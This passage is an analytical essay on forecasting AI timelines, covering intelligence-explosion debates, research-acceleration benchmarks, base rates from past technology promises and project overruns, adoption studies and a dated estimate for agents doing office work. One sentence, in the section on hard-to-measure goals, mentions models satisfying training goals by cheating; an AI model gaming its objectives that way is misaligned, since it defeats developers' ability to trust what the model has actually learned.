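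In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but have not settled on why. After such a large surprise, forecasters should be less sure of their next date, which could be too early or too late. The group had already brought its forecasts forward in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

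Patel expects AI to bring about as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so the speed-up would be roughly sixfold, compared with the twofold speed-up METR found.

Christiano, who lost the bet on robotaxis, has also argued on Patel's podcast that extreme superintelligence could come soon. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says the disagreement with Christiano and Kokotajlo is mainly about the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI keeps improving its own methods without more chips or new real-world data, and each improvement speeds up the next until years of progress happen in months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this scenario a high probability.

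In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil predicted that by next year AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median for full automation is 13 years later. If 2029 arrives without an intelligence explosion, that will count only modestly in Erdil's favour, because Kokotajlo put the chance of one by then at just over 50%.

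### Whether progress keeps speeding up

The disagreement over self-improvement is partly about how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI's methods also doubles the amount of research AI can do in a month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long. If the first takes eight months, the next three take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and any number of doublings fits into 32 months. But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, so the first three take 8, 12 and 18 months and progress slows down.

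These sums leave out the computing power that experiments need. If computing power stays fixed and matters as much as labour, as in Cotra's model, doubling the labour multiplies the pace of research by only √2, or about 1.41. Even in the favourable case, each doubling would then take 1.5 ÷ 1.41 = 1.06 times as long as the last, so there would be no explosion.

People who expect an explosion reply that AI can make better use of the chips it has. A researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment gains as much as one with twice the computing power, and TasteVal suggests that models are improving quickly at this. If the models' choice of experiments improved as fast as their labour grew, the favourable case would hold again. It is unclear whether a skill measured on one chip carries over to experiments on thousands.

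METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of computing power is about to stop progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. The finding also covers only one year, while a software-only singularity requires many doublings.

### Goals that are hard to measure

Critics of the argument's first step reply that defining a good measure is most of the work. Cindy Wu argues that developers have to turn vague aims into goals that a model can't satisfy by cheating, which takes carefully made data and training environments. Patel answered in November that AI research already has good measures, such as the loss on unseen text, the number of open mathematical problems a model solves, and how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. He added that methods developed for one measure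 often help elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and later used it to generate images.

TasteVal offers a small test of this dispute. On four of its problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. Without the official score, the newer model's multiplier was still more than nine times the older one's. Hiding the score seems to lower performance without preventing newer models from improving on older ones.

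Judging ideas before anyone has tested them looks harder for AI. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which opinion was fairly clear. They estimate that a human researcher would match the benchmark's choice 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

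*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose research using only literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short of matching its concrete approaches. A proposal that nobody pursued could still be good, so this result is better evidence that the models' ideas differ from researchers' than that they are worse.

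Patel concedes that progress so far has been narrow. He says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", and he thinks today's AI is still worse than people at almost everything. A video editor works entirely on a computer and needs no licence, so regulation and robotics can't explain the gap. But no program can judge whether an edit is good, and much of the job is learning what a particular client likes.

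The concession matters most for the fourth step. Training on problems with checkable answers produced abilities that help in other fields, as Patel argues, but the model that solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics still couldn't take over this ordinary job. Patel answers that faster research will soon produce a successor that learns as people do. Kokotajlo likewise expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data to "melt away" once progress accelerates. Both may be right, but they are forecasting a new ability, whereas METR and TasteVal measured faster progress on well-specified tasks.

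Reliability raises a similar difficulty. At the current rate of improvement, agents would need another 3 to 4.5 years to reach 99.99% success on METR's hour-long tasks. Doubling that rate would cut the time to between 1.5 and 2.25 years. This assumes that faster research would speed up gains in reliability as much as gains in test scores, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency had lagged well behind their accuracy.

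### Data and customers that arrive slowly

Some information takes time to appear. The Swedish breast-screening researchers could not count the cancers that surfaced between screenings until the next screening was due, and more AI labour would not have made those cancers appear sooner. Waymo learned how its cars behave in a citywide power cut only when one happened. AI can build better simulations and suggest faults to look for, but someone still has to check the simulations against real events.

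This is less of a problem for work done on computers, because an agent can often see the result at once. A company also controls its own research, which may be why the share of tasks led by AI at Anthropic could rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months. Anthropic didn't need to persuade a customer, an insurer or a regulator.

Most other firms do. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that the speed at which organisations adapt limits AI's effects, however fast the technology improves. The usual formula for speeding up part of a job makes their point precise. If a fraction *a* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

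1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

times as fast.

A hospital might expect to spend ten months preparing an agent to book its patients' scans, with six months for connecting computer systems and writing tests and four for legal approval and training staff. An AI that does the computer work ten times as fast would cut the project to 4.6 months, making the whole project 2.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would cut it only to four months. To finish sooner than that, the hospital would have to change its approval process or the way it trains staff.

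Forecasters who expect faster adoption can answer that the four months aren't fixed. An AI could prepare the legal documents and train staff individually, and a new clinic built around AI might skip much of the reorganisation, like the new factories that made full use of electric motors. But if an approval takes a month because the committee meets once a month, a perfect application wouldn't speed it up.

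### Computers that design computer chips

Chip design is a partial precedent for machines that help build better machines. In 1970 and 1971 a few people at Intel designed the company's first microprocessor, the 4004, largely by hand. Draftspeople cut the pattern for its 2,300 transistors out of plastic film. Over the next two decades, engineers wrote programs that simulated circuits, arranged components and eventually turned a written description of a chip's behaviour into a detailed design. Each generation of chips ran these programs faster, which helped engineers design the next.

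Development times did not shrink.

| Processor | Transistors | Approximate development time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel 4004 (1971) | 2,300 | One year |
| Intel 8086 (1978) | 29,000 | Two years |
| AMD's first Zen processor (2017) | 4.8 billion | Four years |

Between the first and last of these, the number of transistors grew about two million times. Many of them sit in repeated blocks of memory, but even so, nobody could have designed the Zen chip by hand, so the tools made engineers vastly more productive. Companies used the gain to build more complicated chips, and they also hired far more engineers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The machines improved exponentially for decades, but the time between doublings didn't fall sharply.

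Other parts of the work also resisted automation. In 2021 Google reported that an AI program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months, though other researchers dispute how good the results were. A factory still needs about three months to make an advanced chip, and engineers have to find mistakes in the design before sending it there. In a 2024 industry survey for Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14% of projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing run, and 75% ran late.

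AI research could move faster than chip design did because AI models have started to choose experiments, whereas chip-design programs never decided what to build. A new training method also needs no factory, although testing it at full scale can take months.

The design tools saved a great deal of time when the goal stayed the same. By the early 1980s, a small group of students and professors at Berkeley could design a processor with more transistors than the 8086 in about a year. AI could also shorten the time needed to reach a fixed goal, such as an agent that does the video editor's job as it exists today. But if developers' ambitions grow as fast as their tools improve, the next large system may take as long to build as the last one.

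## What base rates the record gives

A forecaster can start with the base rate, which is how often earlier promises came true on time, though AI may turn out to be an exception. The past cases used to calculate the base rate are called the reference class, and the choice of cases can change the forecast by decades.

### The cases side by side

The table scores 18 dated forecasts, most from developers and a few from outside forecasters. A narrow goal is a few machines, one measured result, or a service in a limited area. A broad goal is a system that works for almost anyone or almost anywhere, reaches mass use, or replaces most of a job. The goal columns show delay factors. For goals that nobody has reached, the factor is a lower bound as of December 2026.

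| Forecast | Already working | Time promised | Narrow goal | Broad goal | New idea needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bush, 1942: atomic bomb | Fission in the laboratory | Under 3 years | 1.2 | – | For the plutonium bomb |
| Dostert, 1954: translation | About 60 chosen sentences | 5 years | Weather bulletins, 4.6 | Free public service, 10 | For the broad goal |
| Bhabha, 1955: fusion | Hydrogen bomb | 20 years | A megawatt in an experiment, 1.8 | Electricity, at least 3.5 | Unknown |
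| Kennedy, 1961: Moon landing | Rockets that reach orbit | 8.6 years | 0.95 | – | No |
| Roberts, 1971: speech recognition | Small laboratory systems | 5 years | 1,000 words, 1 | 10,000 words from anyone, more than 5 | For the broad goal |
| NIF, 2009: laser ignition | The finished lasers | 3 years | About 4 | – | Unclear |
| ITER, 2010: first operation | Smaller tokamaks | 8 years | At least 2 | – | Probably not |
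| Google, by 2015: driverless service | Test cars with safety drivers | 5 years | Part of the Phoenix area, 1 | – | Probably not |
| Musk, 2015: car that drives anywhere | Test cars with safety drivers | 2 years | – | At least 5.5 | Unknown |
| Christiano, 2016: robotaxis in ten cities | Test cars with safety drivers | 7.4 years | 1.4 | – | Unclear |
| Ford, 2016: mass-produced robotaxis | Test cars with safety drivers | 5 years | – | At least 2 | Unknown |
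| Lyft, 2016: most rides driverless | Test cars with safety drivers | 5 years | – | At least 2 | Unknown |
| Hinton, 2016: AI replaces radiologists | Networks that recognise images | 5 years, or 10 at most | – | At least 2, or 1 for the later date | Unknown |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless service | Test cars with safety drivers | 2 years | One city, 2 | Several cities, at least 2 | Unclear |
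| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 50% on MATH | A score of 6.9% | About 4 years | 0.2 | – | Unclear |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any person | Language models in wide use | 1 year | – | At least 1.9 | Unknown |
| Hassabis, 2025: a Millennium problem | Reasoning models | 12–18 months | 1.1–1.7 | – | Unclear |
| A software firm, 2025: twice the code | AI coding tools | 1 year | 0.8 | – | No |

The 13 narrow goals have a median delay factor of 1.4, and six of them were met early or no more than 20% late. None of the nine broad goals was met on time, and only translation and speech recognition have been met so far. The median delay factor for broad goals is at least 2 and could be much higher, because the delays on the unmet goals are still growing.

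For three of the forecasts, the factor depends heavily on the choice of goal. Changing the goal from an experiment to electricity raises Bhabha's factor from 1.8 to at least 3.5. A change of goal also raises Dostert's from 4.6 to 10 and Roberts's from 1 to more than 5. Whether a project needs a new idea predicts delay less well. The plutonium bomb was nearly on time despite needing one, and ITER is years late though it probably doesn't need any.

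Leaving out unfinished goals would make the record look better than it is. The median of all 22 scores is at least 2, but the median for the goals already reached is 1.4.

None of the nine broad promises was met on time, but the next one could still be. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives a chance of 1 in 11, or 9%. This figure is shaky because four of the nine promises are about driverless cars and tended to fail for the same reasons.

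### Plants, weapons and software

Larger datasets come from project records, which are less biased towards famous failures. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) used data from 34 companies to study 44 North American plants for processing chemicals, oil and minerals. Most of the plants used some technology that was new to commercial operation. The study compared each cost estimate with the final cost, after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, new regulations and changes in what the owner wanted.

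Estimates made during research and development averaged 49% of the final cost, so plants typically cost about twice what their developers had expected. Companies usually assumed that such early estimates were accurate to within 40%. Estimates made after detailed engineering was complete averaged 93% of the final cost. Claims that only engineering remains usually come at the earlier stage, before anyone has drawn up the detailed plans that make estimates accurate.

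Many of the finished plants also worked poorly. Of 43 plants with production records, 22 ran below 85% of their planned capacity in the second half of their first year, and almost a quarter ran at half or less. Merrow and colleagues found that four facts, all available early in a project, accounted for about 90% of the variation:

output = 85.8 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 17.9*S*

Output is a percentage of planned capacity. *N* is the number of steps that nobody had used commercially, and *B* is the percentage of the heat and material calculations based on data from earlier plants. *W* is the difficulty of handling waste, rated from 0 to 5, and *S* is 1 if the plant processes solids and 0 otherwise.

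For a plant that processes liquids, with *B* at 54, *W* at 2 and no new steps, the formula predicts 95% of planned output. With three new steps it predicts 66%, or 48% if the plant also handles solids. The formula would probably be less accurate for new plants, because the researchers chose these four facts from a longer list to fit only 43 cases.

In chemical plants, combining proven steps in a new way was only weakly linked to poor output. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to build AI products from parts that already work. But unlike a chemical company, which controls its whole plant, an AI company has to fit its product into other firms' systems.

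Weapons programmes allow a more direct test of whether it helps to start with technology that works. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compared programmes whose key technologies were mature when development began with programmes whose key technologies were not. It counted a technology as mature if a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. Its 2007 report, *Defense Acquisitions*, covered 62 programmes.

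| | Mature technology | Immature technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in development cost, larger programmes counting more | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Growth in development cost, all programmes counting equally | 7% | 56% |
| Average delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |

Only 16% of programmes began with fully mature technology, so the favourable figures come from about ten programmes at most. Those programmes may also have had easier goals. For the 27 programmes with complete data, expected development time had grown from 98.9 to 124.6 months, a delay factor of about 1.26, and could still grow. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a later report with the same main title, found that 21% of programmes in the 2008 portfolio were on track to meet their original cost and schedule goals.

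The Defense Department has since created a faster route, meant to take five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) has the largest dataset. It compares actual with estimated costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types, measured from the final decision to invest and excluding inflation.

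| Type of project | Average actual cost ÷ estimate | Share more than 50% over budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 1.39 | 27% |
| Information technology (IT) | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 2.20 | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 3.33 | 52% |

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* reports that 61% of solar projects came in on or under budget, compared with 3% of nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the main reason is modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, so builders learn quickly and a fault in one panel doesn't stop the rest, while a nuclear plant is mostly custom work. An AI agent is even easier to copy than a solar panel, but fitting it into a particular hospital or bank is closer to custom building. The true averages are probably worse than the recorded ones, because well-run organisations are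 more likely to keep good records and share them.

The IT average also hides how uneven the results are. In a sample of 5,392 IT projects, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found an average cost ratio of 1.8 but a median of 1.0. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, and a few disasters pulled up the average. The researchers also had schedules for 962 projects, and the late ones followed a power law. For a project at least 8% late, the chance that its delay factor exceeds *x* is about

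(*x* / 1.08)^(−2.3).

About 24% of these late projects therefore took more than twice the planned time. Of those, about 20% (2^(−2.3)) took more than four times the planned time. So a project that has already taken twice its planned time may still be far from finished. Including cancelled projects, which the data leave out, would make the record worse.

Finishing on time also doesn't guarantee that a project is useful. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met their budget and schedule, and that fewer than 1% also delivered the promised benefits.

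### From first use to wide use

Most of these records end soon after a project starts working, but transformative deployment also requires many people to use the result. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of how 12 inventions spread among large American firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. After the first firm adopted an invention, half of the firms took between 0.9 and 15 years to do so, and the average was 7.8 years. Inventions spread faster when they were more profitable and needed less investment, which should help AI agents spread.

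In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than 100 years for steamships and less than 20 for personal computers, and newer technologies generally spread faster. These figures measure when a technology arrived in a country, so widespread use came later. But the average includes many poor countries, which makes it a bad guide to how quickly American offices will adopt AI.

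Both studies also leave out inventions that never spread, so they can't show how likely a new product is to succeed. They are more useful for estimating how long a successful one takes to spread.

### How accurate forecasts have been

People often say that AI has always been 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this against 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts.

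The second finding was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the two authors had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Some people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts by profession, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people outside AI and futurism. This difference doesn't show which group was more accurate.

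Muehlhauser (2016) doubts that AI has gone through repeated cycles of hype about human-level machines. He read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their sources. Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems with narrow uses. Even in 1972, 42% of 67 computer scientists surveyed expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, and only 27% expected it within 20. In one of the most quoted forecasts, Marvin Minsky supposedly said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away. The quotation comes from a magazine article, and Minsky said it was made up.

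Other early forecasts are genuine. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, 40 years after the prediction, which gives a factor of 4. In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and in 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. Neither has happened, so the factors are at least 3.3 for Simon's forecast and at least 4 for Good's.

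Adding these three forecasts to the table leaves the median for narrow goals at 1.4 but raises the median for broad goals from at least 2 to at least 3.3. The median for broad goals therefore depends heavily on whether the table includes two old forecasts that happen to be famous.

Published forecasts aren't a fair sample of what people believe. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still considers such forecasts fairly informative.

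Retrospective studies of other technologies found that forecasts were more accurate for information technologies than for physical ones. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel judged about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in other fields. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti also found a large difference in accuracy between 1990s forecasts of military information technologies and those of military technologies meant to have physical effects. This is a reason to trust forecasts about AI agents that do office work more than forecasts about household robots, at least on what the technology will be able to do.

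### Successes that are easy to forget

Few people write about projects that finished as planned, so a list of well-known cases probably contains too many failures. These projects were on time or early:

- The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003, for a factor of about 0.85. It left about 8% of the genome unread until 2022, so its goal was narrower than its name suggests.
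- The US Navy sent its Polaris missile to sea in 1960, against an original target of 1963, for a factor of about 0.6.
- In early 2020 American health officials expected a Covid-19 vaccine in 12 to 18 months, and regulators authorised the first that December, for a factor of about 0.7.

Adding these three cases lowers the median for narrow goals from 1.4 to 1.1, so the apparent delay depends heavily on which ones come to mind.

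There are fewer successes to add among broad goals with a fixed date, but smallpox eradication is one. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967 with a ten-year target, and the last natural infection occurred in October 1977, so its factor is 1.1. The campaign had an effective vaccine from the start, but effective polio vaccines also existed when governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate that disease by 2000, and polio's factor is at least 3. With both diseases in the table, the median factor for broad goals is still at least 2, and the corrected chance of being on time rises from 9% to 15%.

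It is easy to forget successes, and even easier to choose a reference class that suits a conclusion. Here is what different classes imply for a two-year promise made in December 2026.

| Past cases used | Delay factor | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast of AI scores on MATH | 0.2 | Spring 2027 |
| Atomic bomb and Moon landing | About 1.1 | Early 2029 |
| 27 American weapons programmes | 1.26 | Mid-2029 |
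| Robotaxis in ten cities | 1.4 | Autumn 2029 |
| Musk's car that drives anywhere | At least 5.5 | Late 2037 or later |
| Free public machine translation | 10 | 2046 |

Each of these reference classes has a real similarity to AI agents that could justify using it. Choosing the class before calculating its base rate reduces the risk of cherry-picking, as does reporting the rates for several classes.

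Forecasters can also go wrong by deciding that a project is too unusual for any past case to apply. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025) describes a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost risk of dismantling nuclear plants, which few people had done. The official proposed using overruns on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' later data, 16 nuclear dismantling projects cost 1.34 times their estimates on average, compared with 1.26 for bridges and 1.36 for tunnels, so an imperfect reference class would have given a good first estimate.

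### Two years to most office work

Suppose someone claims in December 2026 that AI agents will do most remote office work within two years. The claim combines three goals that could be reached years apart, so it helps to adjust the forecast for each one separately.

**Capability.** Agents first have to succeed on at least half of a fair sample of office work, which is a narrow goal. The three narrow cases from recent AI (MATH, the Millennium problem and the firm's code output) have a median factor of 0.8, and the other ten have a median of 1.6. Multiplying the two-year promise by these factors gives 1.6 years on the recent AI record and 3.2 years on the other cases. The geometric mean of the two factors, which gives both groups equal weight, is 1.13, or 2.3 years.

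Suppose firms will let agents run unattended, without checking each action, once the agents succeed 99% of the time. Going from 50% to 99% success cuts the failure rate fiftyfold, or by 1.7 nines (log₁₀ 50). At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, this takes about 3.5 years. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, it takes 26 to 35 months, or roughly 2.5 years. The geometric mean of the two estimates is about 3 years. Some work will need a success rate higher or lower than 99%.

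**Wide adoption.** No record yet exists of how quickly firms hand whole jobs to unattended agents, so this section uses the inventions Mansfield studied instead. Half of large firms adopted them within 7.8 years on average, and within 0.9 years in the fastest case. The geometric mean of those two figures is 2.6 years.

| Goal | Older cases | Equal weight | Recent AI and fastest adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
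| Agents can do half of the work | Early 2030 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| They do it unattended, with 99% success | Mid-2033 | Spring 2032 | Early 2031 |
| Half of large firms use them this way | Mid-2041 | Late 2034 | Late 2031 |

The estimate in the last row adds the stages together, so it is too late if firms begin reorganising before agents are fully reliable. It could also be too early, because a firm that uses agents for some jobs may still give most of its work to people.

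Where current evidence is available, it should count for more than old cases. The top score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects is already above 40% and rising quickly, so it could pass 50% in 2027. But freelancers get a complete brief, while office workers often have to find out what their colleagues want. So the estimate in the first row is probably too late for well-specified projects, but may still be about right for office work in general.

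If AI-assisted research also doubled the pace of reliability gains, the last date in the fastest column would move from late 2031 to autumn 2030, still almost two years after the full claim's deadline. A reasonable estimate of the claim's chance of coming true on time is below 10%. A higher estimate is reasonable for forecasters who, like Lifland and colleagues, think AI better than top experts at virtually everything could well arrive before 2028, because firms would then have at least a year to deploy it before the deadline.

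The slowest and fastest columns end 9.5 years apart. Different assumptions about adoption account for 6.9 of those years, capability for 1.6 and reliability for 1.0. Data on how quickly firms give whole jobs to agents would therefore improve this forecast more than another test score would.
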